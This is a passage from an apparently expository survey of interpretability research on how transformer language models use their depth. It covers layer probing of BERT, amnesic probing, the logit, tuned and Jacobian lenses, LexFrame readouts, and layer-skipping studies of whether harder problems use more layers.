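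Their main objection is that a task can rank late because it gains a little from many layers, as the last three in the order do. If gains were perfectly even across 24 layers, the expected layer would be 12.5, however early the probe began to do well. A task that gains mostly from the first few layers gets a much lower number. The ranking may therefore reflect how widely a task's gains are spread rather than when the information first appears. Consistent with this explanation, the largest gain in every task came within the first four layers, and in six of the eight it came at the first layer. Tasks with less even gains also tended to come earlier in the pipeline, with a strong correlation of −0.87.

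Niu and colleagues also object to averaging layer numbers at all, because nobody has shown that the step from layer 3 to layer 4 involves as much processing as the step from 10 to 11. They tried a measure that uses only the ranking of the gains, which they had to read off published charts. Its correlation with the pipeline order was 0.79 in the direction Tenney and colleagues would predict. The order is weaker under this measure but still present. Niu and colleagues call the claim inconclusive and say the data fit equally well with surface, syntactic and semantic information running in parallel through the layers, with semantic information spread more evenly.

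They also re-examined a related claim by Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), who trained separate probes on each layer of BERT-base and concluded that surface information is at the bottom, syntax in the middle and meaning at the top. These were the best layers for their ten tasks:

| Kind of task | Best layer for each task |
|---|---|
| Surface | Sentence length 3, which words occur 4 |
| Syntactic | Depth of the parse tree 6, top-level phrases 7, swapped neighbouring words 9 |
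| Semantic | Number of the subject 6, number of the object 7, tense 9, swapped clauses 9, a word that doesn't fit 12 |

The surface tasks peak first, but all the syntactic tasks and four of the five semantic tasks peak between layers 6 and 9. Some of these peaks are very slight. For tense, probe accuracy at layers 6 and 11 differs by only about 0.3%.

Niu and colleagues then built a probe, GridLoc, that learns separate weights for layers and word positions in each sentence. They ran it on the same ten tasks with 20 random starts. The most heavily weighted layer again separated surface tasks from the rest, but it did little to separate syntax from meaning. That layer also varied between sentences, with a standard deviation that reached 2.4 layers on the tense task. For spotting swapped words, changing only the random start reduced the standard deviation from 2.2 layers to 0.8. The weights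 on word positions were much steadier. For example, the tense probe relied on the verb at nearly every layer.

### Distance between words

*Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First* (Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend, 2021) confirmed the measurements of Tenney and colleagues but proposed a different cause for the order. Tasks differ in how far apart the relevant words are. A name usually takes up a few neighbouring words, while a pronoun may refer to something much earlier in the sentence. If BERT needs more layers to connect distant words, coreference will appear in later layers even if BERT doesn't process meaning later than grammar.

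To test this, they grouped the examples in seven tasks by distance and calculated the expected layer for each group in BERT-base. For coreference, semantic roles, dependencies and relations between entities, the expected layer rose as they included examples with longer distances. Dependencies had a lower expected layer than names at every range of distances, but the order would reverse in a dataset with only long dependencies and short names.

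Slobodkin and colleagues could produce 196 different rankings of the seven tasks by choosing the distances freely for each task. Seven tasks can be ranked in 5,040 ways, so about 96% of the rankings were impossible to produce even with extreme choices. In a more realistic test, they gave two tasks the same mix of distances. The gap between the tasks' expected layers shrank by 86% for one pair, but grew or changed sign for others. Part of the published order is therefore due to the sentences in the test sets, and researchers need to match distances before comparing tasks.

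### Erasing a property from the activations

All of these studies dispute how to interpret readings. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, intervened on BERT-base instead. They removed a property from its activations and measured how well it could still predict words. The removal works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations.
2. Project the activations so that the directions the classifier used become zero. For a single direction $w$ of length 1, the new activations are $h'=h-(w^\top h)\,w$.
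3. Train a new classifier on the result and repeat, until a linear classifier does no better than always giving the most common label (within one point).

As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The table shows the results for the last layer, with all the words in the sentence visible to BERT. Without any removal, BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the most common label | Word prediction, property removed | Word prediction, random directions removed |
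|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Phrase boundaries and parts of speech show the clearest contrast. A probe finds phrase boundaries with about 84% accuracy, yet removing them doesn't harm word prediction at this layer. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have finished using them in earlier layers. Removing the 12 parts of speech harms word prediction far more than removing random directions does.

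Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from removal ($p=0.87$). This result depends heavily on dependency labels, which have the lowest probe accuracy and the largest loss. Removing these labels meant removing 738 of the 768 directions in the activations, and removing as many random directions did nearly as much harm. If we first subtract the harm from random removal, the figures in the table give a rank correlation of about 0.6. Six properties are too few to support either result. Phrase boundaries are clearer evidence than the correlation, because a probe can recover them at this layer but BERT does not need them there.

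Elazar and colleagues also examined BERT's mistakes by hiding each word, as in training, and having BERT predict it. After they removed part-of-speech information, accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82% to 17%, while accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. In some sentences, BERT predicted "rotate" instead of "and", and "say" instead of "of". One would expect these errors if BERT could no longer distinguish grammatical words from words with more content.

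### Which layers need parts of speech

When Elazar and colleagues removed properties from one layer at a time, the results only partly matched the pipeline. With the words visible, as in Tenney and colleagues' experiments, removing parts of speech did the most harm at layer 11 of 12, where it lowered performance by 41 points more than random removal did. Probes could read parts of speech with over 80% accuracy at every layer. Removing the type of a name also did the most harm at layer 11, which agrees better with its later place in the pipeline.

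The late peak for parts of speech may be partly due to the method. After a removal in the first seven layers, probes on later layers still recovered most of the information, losing only 6 to 13 points of accuracy, compared with 17 to 46 points after a removal in a higher layer. An early removal may do little harm because BERT has more layers left in which to rebuild the lost information.

When the words were hidden, the order was different again. Removing part-of-speech information did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could recover it accurately only towards the end of the network. Names mattered most at layer 4, and phrase boundaries around layers 5 to 7. Most of these peaks are in an order closer to the pipeline's, but Tenney and colleagues did not test this setting.

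### Why erasing directions is also an imperfect test

A small effect doesn't prove that BERT ignores a property, because the procedure stops when a linear classifier can no longer find the property, and BERT's later layers are not linear. On the raw bits of the exclusive-or example, the procedure would remove nothing, and the next layer would still compute the answer. Elazar and colleagues saw a sign of this in BERT. After they removed a property from one layer, probes sometimes did better on later layers than on that layer.

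A large effect can also mislead, because the classifier picks up anything that correlates with the property. A word's position in the sentence correlates with its grammatical role, so removing information about the role may also remove some information about position. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the true labels back to the model and retrained its output layer. Word prediction recovered fully after the removal of 12-class parts of speech but only to 74% after the removal of dependency labels, so removing dependency labels had destroyed other information. Even the full recovery is slightly overstated, since the extra training and labels improved BERT by 3 to 4 points when nothing had been removed.

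### An average order with exceptions

Some sentences break this order. Tenney and colleagues found examples by tracing the probes' predictions for individual sentences. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits", the probes identified Toronto as the recipient of the action by layer 3, but its label changed from a place to an organisation (a sports team) only between layers 3 and 7. In "china today blacked out a cnn interview", the probes first labelled "today" as a common noun and a date, then switched to a proper noun and an organisation by layer 5.

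Coreference can become available later than parts of speech on average over thousands of sentences, even if the tag changes last in some of them. This is a good reply to the variation that Niu and colleagues found between sentences. It doesn't answer the other two objections, because distances between words and widely spread gains both affect the average itself.

*What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) tested a Dutch version of BERT and a multilingual one on four tasks and found roughly the same order in both. The most informative layers were consistently earlier in the multilingual model. A closer study of part-of-speech tagging suggested that the order is less clear-cut than it first appeared.

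BERT's order may not carry over to current language models such as Llama, which read from left to right, so a word's activations can't draw on the words after it. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) cites recent work on Llama and OLMo which suggests that the shift from surface features to abstract ones happens earlier than in older models, in the early to middle layers. This supports a broad progression from surface to abstract, which was also the best-supported part of the order in BERT, but it doesn't test whether syntax comes before meaning.

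Researchers can also look for this order by giving a model sentences that contain errors. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) summarises previous findings that grammatical errors usually produce a measurable reaction in earlier layers than errors of meaning do. Violations of common sense often produced no clear reaction at any intermediate layer, so their depth could not be measured in those cases.

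## Reading a language model's answer before its last layer

The probes on BERT needed labelled sentences and a separate classifier for each task. A language model that predicts the next word already contains a classifier, its output layer, and researchers can apply it to the activations of any layer to see which word it would predict. The depth they measure depends heavily on the method they use. On the same two models and text, one method shows the final answer in place for about 80% of the layers, while two others show it for 3% to 11%.

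### The residual stream and the logit lens

For each token in a text (a word or a piece of a word), a transformer keeps a vector of activations, and every layer adds something to it. This running vector is the residual stream. If $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, then

$$h_\ell=h_{\ell-1}+F_\ell(h_{\ell-1}),$$

where $F_\ell$ is the layer's update. Part of the update comes from attention, which also draws on the vectors of earlier tokens. The rest comes from a feed-forward block, which works on one token's vector alone.

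After the last layer $L$, the model normalises the vector, which brings its numbers to a standard scale, and multiplies it by a matrix $W_U$ that has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives the logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities for the next token. Because each layer adds to what is already there, we can write the logits in terms of any earlier vector:

$$z=W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_L)=W_U\,\mathrm{LN}\Big(h_\ell+\sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L}F_k(h_{k-1})\Big),$$

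where LN is the final normalisation. The logit lens leaves out the sum:

$$z_\ell^{\text{logit}}=W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_\ell).$$

In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues credit the method to a researcher who writes as nostalgebraist. In 2020, nostalgebraist found that GPT-2's predictions, read this way, move fairly steadily towards its final prediction.

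### Why the output layer can misread an earlier vector

The logit lens works much less well on some other models. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, Belrose and colleagues found that its top prediction was often the input token in more than half the layers. In the passage they show for GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave no sensible predictions before layer 21. The logit lens also consistently favoured certain tokens. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average prediction over a large sample of text diverged from the model's by 4 to 5 bits, whereas the average predictions of a small and a large Pythia model differ by 0.0068 bits.

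One reason the logit lens can give a wrong answer at an early layer is that the later layers may add nearly the same vector for every input, which the lens leaves out. Suppose the vocabulary contains only "Paris" and "Rome", the model's internal vector consists of their two scores, and there is no normalisation. After layer 10, the internal vector is $(2,3)$ for a prompt about the capital of France and $(0,3)$ for one about Italy. The later layers add $(2,0)$ to both, so the model ends at $(4,3)$ for France and answers "Paris", and ends at $(2,3)$ for Italy and answers "Rome". The logit lens at layer 10 gives "Rome" for both, although the two vectors already differ.

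The way the vector's dimensions vary also changes with depth. A few dimensions often vary far more than the rest, and these differ between layers. In Pythia 12B, two dimensions start to dominate the variation at layer 4. Even with such dimensions excluded, the way the dimensions vary together drifts gradually from layer to layer and often changes sharply at the end.

### The tuned lens

To correct for these differences, Belrose and colleagues give each layer a learned matrix $A_\ell$ and a learned vector $b_\ell$:

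$$z_\ell^{\text{tuned}}=W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(A_\ell h_\ell+b_\ell).$$

In the Paris example, $b_{10}=(2,0)$ alone would make both readings correct. Training keeps the model's weights frozen and chooses $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ so that the lens's probabilities match the model's final probabilities as closely as possible. Since the target is the model's own output and not the correct next word, training doesn't reward the lens for correct predictions that the model doesn't make.

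The tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens in every model family that Belrose and colleagues tested. But its training also encourages it to imitate the average effect of the later layers, so its predictions partly reflect what the vector will become. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) therefore chose the logit lens in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, since they wanted to know how close each layer's vector is to one from which the output layer can read the answer directly. Barez and colleagues warn that the tuned lens may hide intermediate steps, and cite evidence that it skips them more than the logit lens does.

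Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the lens uses the same information as the model. They searched for the direction in the residual stream whose erasure changed the lens's prediction most, then for the most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on. To erase a direction, they replaced the vector's component along that direction with its average value. They then erased the same directions in the model and ran the remaining layers. At layer 18 of the 24-layer Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the lens had a rank correlation of 0.89 with its influence on the model's output. They found no direction that influenced the lens but not the model.

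A second test checked whether changing the vector shifted the lens's prediction and the model's output in the same way. The researchers replaced the vector's components along the ten most influential directions with those from another text, then compared the two shifts. In Pythia 160M, the shifts agreed better in later layers, and somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

These are good reasons to think that the tuned lens reads directions the model responds to. But the model may not have its answer by that layer, because the direction could represent France, and later layers could use it to compute the capital.

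The choice of lens can reverse a conclusion. Belrose and colleagues compared the layer at which Pythia 12B's answer to each example settled with how late in training that answer became fixed. On a task of recognising duplicate questions, the correlation was 0.585 with the tuned lens and −0.340 with the logit lens. By contrast, *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which examines when open language models can explain closed ones, repeated a layer-by-layer analysis with tuned lenses and found no sign of a significant difference, although the repeat used only one random seed and a few depths.

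### One answer at three depths

In *Lexical Reference Frames*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give an example from OLMo3-7B, a 32-layer model that continues "A review of Boulter's performance in The" with "Guardian". They read every fourth layer. Their own method gives "Guardian" from layer 16 on, the Jacobian lens from layer 20 and the logit lens from layer 24.

The Jacobian lens is a recent method that uses the model's derivatives. According to Barez and colleagues, it measures how a small change to the vector at one token would change the final vectors at that token and all later ones, and averages this over many prompts:

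$$J_\ell=\mathbb E\left[\frac{\partial h^{t'}_{L}}{\partial h^{t}_{\ell}}\right]\ \text{over prompts and positions } t'\ge t,\qquad z_\ell^{\text{Jac}}=W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(J_\ell h_\ell).$$

The method of Gu and colleagues, LexFrame, has no fixed map for each layer. It passes the vector through the model's own remaining layers, but limits how many times information can move between tokens. There are several versions:

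- LexFrame[0] allows no further attention to other tokens. It replaces each layer's attention output with an estimate computed from the token's own vector. A linear regression on ordinary text supplies the estimate.
- LexFrame[1] lets the token attend to earlier tokens in every remaining layer. The earlier tokens' vectors move up through the layers by the rules of LexFrame[0].
- LexFrame[2] adds another round of attention, so information can travel from one earlier token to another and then to the token in question.
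- With no limit on the rounds, the procedure is just the rest of the model.

They tested the methods on SmolLM3-3B, which has 36 layers, and OLMo3-7B, using 64 Wikipedia passages of 128 tokens each. At each of 8,128 positions, they counted how many layers in a row, going back from the last, gave a reading that matched the model's final top token. The table gives the average count as a share of all layers. This measures settling depth from the last layer instead of the first, so a larger share means earlier settling.

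| Reading | What it puts between the layer and the output | Settled share, SmolLM3-3B | Settled share, OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Nothing | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Jacobian lens | One average linear map per layer | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| LexFrame[0] | Remaining layers, attention estimated | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| LexFrame[1] | Remaining layers, one round of attention | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| LexFrame[2] | Remaining layers, two rounds of attention | 0.89 | 0.90 |
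| No limit | The rest of the model | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last row follows from the definition. In SmolLM3-3B, a reader would conclude from LexFrame[1] that the answer is typically in place for about the last 30 layers, but from the logit lens that it appears at about the last layer.

The comparison is not quite fair to either group of methods. The Jacobian lens averages effects on all later tokens, and Barez and colleagues describe its aim as showing what the model is computing, not what it will predict next, so its low share doesn't mean it fails at that aim. Gu and colleagues also left out the tuned lens because its training uses the same output they score the readings against. That concern is reasonable, but using separate texts for training and testing would largely address it. The tuned lens would probably have been the strongest competitor.

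### When the readout does the work

The settled share rises with each round of attention because each successive version of LexFrame runs more of the model's remaining computation. The full model has the earliest reading in the table and "settles" before its first layer has run, so early settling is a poor reason to prefer a readout.

LexFrame[1] can match a model's final answer before any layer has run. When Gu and colleagues applied it to the input embeddings, its top token matched the model's at 42% of positions in SmolLM3-3B and 39% in OLMo3-7B. They cite these fairly low figures as evidence that the method doesn't merely reproduce the output, but the figures are surprisingly high if the method is used to infer depth. Although some next tokens are easy to guess, the readout does all the processing behind these matches.

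Suppose we change the Paris example so that after layer 10 the vector at the last token is $(0,0)$ for both prompts, because the country's name is still represented only at an earlier token. Attention in layer 20 retrieves it. Neither the logit lens nor the tuned lens can distinguish the prompts at layer 10, since the vectors are identical. LexFrame[1] runs layer 20's attention as part of the readout, so it gives the right capital for each prompt at layer 10.

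LexFrame[0] would not make this mistake, because it has no access to the earlier token. But it still runs the later feed-forward blocks, which are nonlinear. If the vector held the two input bits of an exclusive or and a later block computed the answer, LexFrame[0] would output the answer at a layer where the model had not yet computed it.

LexFrame measures something closer to the depth at which the answer is determined. On average, LexFrame[0] had settled for the last 58% of the layers in both models. So from a little before halfway, the token's own vector was typically enough for the remaining layers to reach the final top token without new information from other tokens. The increase to about 82% with LexFrame[1] suggests that in roughly the quarter of the layers before that point, the answer still depended on information that had yet to reach the token from other tokens. Both results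 are useful, but neither shows that the model already represents the answer itself at that depth.

### When the lens misses the answer

A weak lens makes the opposite error, missing information that a layer's vectors contain. LexFrame[0] gets no more context than the logit lens or the Jacobian lens, yet its predictions were much closer to the model's final predictions. Averaged over layers, they diverged by 0.87 nats in SmolLM3-3B and 0.93 in OLMo3-7B (a nat is about 1.4 bits), compared with 29.06 and 5.66 nats for the logit lens. The vectors must therefore have contained a good deal of relevant information that the logit lens missed.

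The logit lens's average agreement with the model's top token also fell during training, from 21% at the first released checkpoint of SmolLM3 to 4% in the finished model. LexFrame's[1] agreement was at least 85% at every checkpoint. A researcher who used only the logit lens might conclude that the model had learned to settle on its answer in later layers. Gu and colleagues show directly that the formats of the middle layers and the output layer diverge during training, and they attribute the decline to this divergence.

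They also prove a limit on lenses that use one fixed direction per token at each layer. At a given vector, the direction that most increases the score for "Guardian" depends on the preceding text. Let $\hat b_1,\dots,\hat b_m$ be these directions in $m$ different contexts, each of length 1, and let $r$ be the lens's fixed direction, also of length 1. The average cosine between $r$ and the model's directions is

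$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m} r^\top\hat b_i=r^\top\bar b\le\lVert\bar b\rVert\approx\sqrt{\kappa_\ell},$$

where $\bar b$ is the average of the $\hat b_i$, and $\kappa_\ell$ is the average cosine between directions from different contexts. In the middle of the two models, the limit is 0.30 and 0.35, while LexFrame[1] reaches 0.97 in both. However, the limit applies only to the directions. As Gu and colleagues acknowledge, a lens trained on the model's output can still bring its predictions closer to that output. The proof therefore doesn't tell us how early a tuned lens would settle.

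Averaging over contexts also affects what the Jacobian lens can find. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) shows that the lens favours directions whose effects grow across layers, change little from one token to the next, and are similar in different contexts. A document's topic has a fairly constant effect, while a word's type changes quickly, so the lens could miss information that matters only for the next token.

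When two lenses disagree, we can't tell from the disagreement alone which one is wrong. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) compared the Jacobian lens with the logit lens in Minerva-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, and found most of the disagreement in the first third of the network. The logit lens is most likely to miss information in those layers, but any method that imitates later layers also has the most computation to add there.

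### Settled in hindsight and ready to exit

Researchers can calculate a settled share only after the model has finished, because it depends on the final answer. A system that stops early to save time doesn't have that answer when it stops. Gu and colleagues tested a simple rule that stops at the first layer where the top token's probability in the reading exceeds a threshold. They chose the threshold on half of the passages so that the early answers matched the model's final answers 95% of the time, then applied it to the other half.

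With LexFrame[1], the rule skipped 45% of the layers in SmolLM3-3B and 42% in OLMo3-7B, about half of the settled shares. With the logit lens or the Jacobian lens, it skipped at most 4%.

A model's answer can stop changing while its probability is still too low to trigger an exit. Even at the last layer, OLMo3-7B gives "Guardian" a probability of only 0.29, with "Times" next at 0.22. An exit rule with a threshold of 0.9 would never stop at this position, although LexFrame[1] had given "Guardian" since layer 16. Lowering the threshold would help here but would also let the system stop on wrong answers elsewhere.

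The lenses' probabilities are also unreliable. In SmolLM3-3B, the gap between confidence and accuracy averaged 63 percentage points for the logit lens and 38 for the Jacobian lens, compared with about 3 for LexFrame[1]. A confidence threshold can't work well if high-confidence answers are often wrong.

Even LexFrame[1] can't save time, because it has to run the layers that the rule is supposed to skip. Reading one layer requires two passes through all the remaining layers, one for the token and one for the simplified versions of the earlier tokens, which is more computation than finishing the original run. Reading every layer of SmolLM3-3B takes about as much computation as running the whole model 37 times. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the method saves no computation, and present the result as a measure of how much depth lens-based exits fail to exploit. It would take a trained exit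 to find out whether a readout that needs little computation could save those layers.

### Checks that could choose between readings

Gu and colleagues applied their method, LexFrame[1], to OLMo3 with random weights. LexFrame's predictions were within 0.11 nats of the network's output, compared with 0.52 for the logit lens. Untrained networks probably spread their probability thinly over the vocabulary, which makes small divergences more likely. Still, LexFrame can match the output of a network that has learned nothing, so a close match is not evidence that training has produced an early answer. The untrained network's settled share would be a more direct baseline for the table.

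Testing a readout on new data can show whether it depends on the text used to fit it. Belrose and colleagues trained a tuned lens on LLaMA 13B and applied it to Vicuna 13B, a chat model made by further training of LLaMA. On conversations, this lens did about as well as one trained on Vicuna itself, and on general text its divergence from Vicuna's output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher. Gu and colleagues fitted LexFrame[1] on three separate sets of text, and its average divergence varied by no more than 0.005 nats within either model. Both methods pass this check, so it doesn't show which one estimates depth better.

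Researchers can learn more by intervening along the directions that a lens reads, and *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) describes how to do this with the Jacobian lens. For a unit direction $d$ that corresponds to a token, they can add $\alpha d$ to the vector to promote the token, or subtract the vector's component along $d$ to remove it. If neither changes the output as expected, the model doesn't use what the lens reads in that way.

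Gu and colleagues ran a test of this kind on the logit lens, the Jacobian lens, LexFrame[1] and the version of LexFrame with no limit. They moved one vector to try to make the model's second-ranked token overtake its first, using steps up to the length of the vector. Averaged over layers, moves along LexFrame[1]'s directions changed the top token in 92% of cases in SmolLM3-3B and 94% in OLMo3-7B. Moves along the logit lens's directions changed it in 69% and 81% of cases, even though the lens's readings had settled for only 3% and 11% of the layers. A direction can therefore strongly affect the output at layers where the lens can't read the final answer from it. These moves can be large, so moves of the same size in random directions would make a good comparison.

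In another test, they replaced the vector at one position with a real vector from another position and measured how much the output changed. The difference between the LexFrame[1] readings of the original and replacement vectors predicted the size of the change, with a rank correlation of 0.94 in SmolLM3-3B and 0.95 in OLMo3-7B. The two lenses reached at most 0.28. This is strong evidence that LexFrame[1] predicts well what the remaining layers will do with a vector. It isn't evidence against the worry about depth, because a readout that runs those layers should predict their effect well.

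Activation patching addresses that worry more directly. In the two versions of the Paris example, a researcher could copy the last token's vector at layer 10 from the prompt about France into the prompt about Italy. In the first version, the answer would change to "Paris", because the vector already distinguishes the countries. In the second version, the answer would stay "Rome", because the later layers would still retrieve "Italy" from the earlier token. LexFrame[1] gives the right answer at layer 10 in both versions, so only patching would show the difference between them.

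A successful patch shows that the vector contains enough information to determine the answer, but later feed-forward blocks may still have to compute it. The logit lens can help here because it shows when the answer appears in the output layer's format. Curth and colleagues use both methods on family stories that require different numbers of reasoning steps.

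## Whether harder questions use more layers

A language model normally runs every layer for every token, however hard the token is to predict, but it may reach some answers in fewer layers than others. In image networks, Baldock and colleagues found that predictions for ambiguous and mislabelled images tended to settle in later layers. Readings from the intermediate layers of language models suggest a similar pattern, but an experiment that skipped layers found no sign that models rely more on later layers for harder problems.

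### Early guesses at common words

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) argue that early layers produce rough predictions, later layers refine them, and easier predictions need fewer layers. They applied the tuned lens to GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. They gave each model Wikipedia passages cut off at random points and recorded the lens's top prediction at every layer.

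In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens account for about 34% of the final predictions but more than 75% of the top predictions at the first layer. Almost 80% of those early predictions change by the last layer. First-layer predictions of tokens outside the 1,000 most frequent nearly always change. Gupta and colleagues explain that the early layers have gathered little context, so a common word is the best available guess.

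However, the guess may come from the lens. If the vector after layer 1 contained no information about the next token, the tuned lens would best match the model's final predictions by always giving their average, so its top prediction would always be the same common token. With the logit lens, rarer tokens dominate the early layers instead. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the logit lens's known problems with early layers, which is plausible.

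They also tested the tuned lens for bias. When they cut the weight of "the" in the loss by a factor of 1,000 and retrained the lens, "the" was still the second most common top prediction in the early layers. This makes it less likely that the lens learned too much from common words. In a second test, the lens gave each token about the same average probability as the final layer does, but a lens that always output those averages would pass too. The readings show that early vectors contain little usable information about the next token, but they don't show that the model itself makes a guess.

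### Which predictions count as easy

Determiners such as "the" first became the lens's top prediction around layer 5 on average in Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, which have 32 layers each. Nouns, verbs and adjectives took until about layer 20. The lens's default to common words probably explains part of this gap, because a lens that always predicts "the" is right from layer 1 whenever the model's final prediction is "the". Gupta and colleagues found a similar gap when they recorded the last time each token entered the top ranks, but this measure has the same problem, because a token that the lens always predicts enters the top ranks only once, at layer 1. It would help to know how often the lens predicts "the" at layer 5 when the final prediction is something else.

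Factual questions avoid this problem because their answers are rarely common words. When the correct answer was a single token, it first became the top prediction at about layer 15 in Pythia-6.9B and layer 20 in Llama3-8B. When the answer had several tokens, the first token became the top prediction at about layer 25 in both models. For three-token answers in Pythia-6.9B, this happened at about layer 27 for the first token, 20 for the second and 12 for the third. Later tokens can be easier to predict because the earlier ones are already in the text, as with "City" after "New York".

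Gupta and colleagues conclude that the first token of a long answer is harder to produce. But they infer this difficulty partly from how many layers the token needs, so the result can't show that difficulty is why it needs more. Also, when the models answered incorrectly, the first token of a longer answer no longer needed more layers than a single-token answer.

Their activation patching experiment is stronger evidence, but for a different claim. Lens results had suggested that in multiple-choice tasks, the permitted answers reach the top ranks in the first half of the model, which then selects one of them in the second half. To test this, the researchers took the last-token vector from a question about a sentence's sentiment and patched it into an exam question with the options A to D. Pythia-6.9B still answered with a letter when they patched early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative"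 when they patched later ones.

The lens correctly predicted the layer of this switch in three of the four models. In Llama3-8B, its prediction was too late because words such as "neutral" ranked among the permitted answers for several layers. The readings and the intervention therefore mostly agree about when a model settles on a type of answer, but neither compares easy questions with hard ones.

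### Skipping one layer at a time

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, made that comparison by intervention. They ran a prompt through the model and recorded each layer's update to the residual stream, $u_l=h_l-h_{l-1}$. Then they ran the prompt again without layer $s$, passing the vector from layer $s-1$ straight to layer $s+1$, and recorded the new updates $\bar u_l$. The effect of layer $s$ on a later layer $l$ is the relative change

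$$e(s,l)=\frac{\lVert u_l-\bar u_l\rVert}{\lVert u_l\rVert}.$$

They took the largest value over all tokens and prompts, since a late layer might matter only for an occasional difficult step. They also measured how much the output probabilities changed.

The main results come from Llama 3.1 70B on ten school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset. Skipping a layer in the first half of the network considerably changed the updates made by later layers, but skipping one in the second half had little effect on them. The late layers still mattered about as much to the output as the early ones.

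In another version, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only up to a chosen token and measured the effects on the tokens after it. Skipping layers in the second half had almost no effect on those later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. They conclude that the second half mainly adjusts the prediction for the current token and does not produce intermediate results that later tokens reuse.

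To compare problems of different difficulty, they calculated a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect $e_l$ on later tokens:

$$d=\frac{\sum_l l\,e_l}{\sum_l e_l}.$$

The experiment used 20 problems for each difficulty level in MATH, a set of complex maths problems, and 20 for each number of hops in MQuAKE, where a hop is one fact the model must look up. The score did not rise with difficulty or the number of hops.

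Another intervention replaced one token's vector at one layer with an uninformative average. In an arithmetic example, all the tokens mattered until about the middle of the network. If the model had done one step of the calculation in each group of layers, the numbers for later steps should have remained important into later layers.

These results count against the idea that Llama models handle longer problems by passing results through more layers. They are weaker evidence that difficulty makes no difference. With 20 examples per level, a small shift would be hard to detect, and a maximum can depend on a single unusual token. The depth score is a weighted average, so it also wouldn't change if every layer's effect grew by the same proportion. And because it measures only effects on later tokens, it misses extra computation in late layers at the token that produces the answer, unless later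 tokens use the result.

Csordás and colleagues also found exceptions. In Qwen 3 32B, the early layers seemed to work independently, and the model began to combine information across tokens only around layer 40. Small transformers trained from scratch on arithmetic used more layers for later steps, though this finding rests on four examples. Fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on the same kind of arithmetic changed little beyond the last one or two tokens before the answer. A transformer can therefore learn to use more depth for later steps, but pretraining on general text may not encourage it.

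### Three thresholds for effective depth

The weak influence of late layers led researchers to ask how much of a model's depth does substantial work, which they call its effective depth. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, set three thresholds for it:

- The cosine similarity between a layer's update and the residual stream changes from negative to positive. A negative value suggests that the layer erases existing features, and a positive value that it strengthens them.
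- The divergence between the logit lens's prediction and the final prediction falls below half of its maximum.
- The overlap between the top five tokens of the logit lens and those of the model first exceeds 0.3.

They applied these to twelve models from the Qwen 2.5 family, including versions trained to write long chains of reasoning. The tasks were HellaSwag (everyday language understanding), GSM8K (grade-school maths) and AIME24 (high-school competition maths). The table gives results for four of the models. Each cell lists the depths for HellaSwag, GSM8K and AIME24 in that order, with the first layer numbered 0.

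| Model | Layers | Similarity changes sign | Divergence halves | Top-five overlap exceeds 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28 | 16, 16, 16 | 20, 22, 23 | 23, 23, 23 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28 | 17, 16, 17 | 20, 1, 24 | 23, 23, 24 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 27, 30, 30 | 40, 40, 42 | 45, 45, 45 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 43, 46, 46 | 60, 57, 59 | 61, 59, 60 |

The choice of threshold affects the measured effective depth far more than the task does. For Qwen2.5-14B on HellaSwag, the effective depth is 27, 40 or 45 of 48 layers, depending on the threshold. The value of 1 in the second row is an example of how a threshold can fail. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their logit-lens measures are somewhat unstable.

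They conclude that effective depth stays largely the same as tasks get harder, but their full results are less uniform. By the first threshold, seven of the twelve models had a greater effective depth on AIME24 than on HellaSwag, and none had a smaller one. By the second threshold, depth rose by one to four layers in all six models with 1.5 or 14 billion parameters, stayed the same in the three with 7 billion and fell slightly in the three with 32 billion. These results don't establish that difficulty affects depth, because HellaSwag's everyday sentences and AIME24's competition maths differ in many other ways.

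The models trained for long reasoning had no greater effective depth than the models they were trained from. Hu and colleagues attribute the reasoning models' better answers to longer written reasoning rather than deeper computation for each token. Such a model could therefore write more tokens for a harder question without using more layers per token.

### Easy tokens in a hard answer

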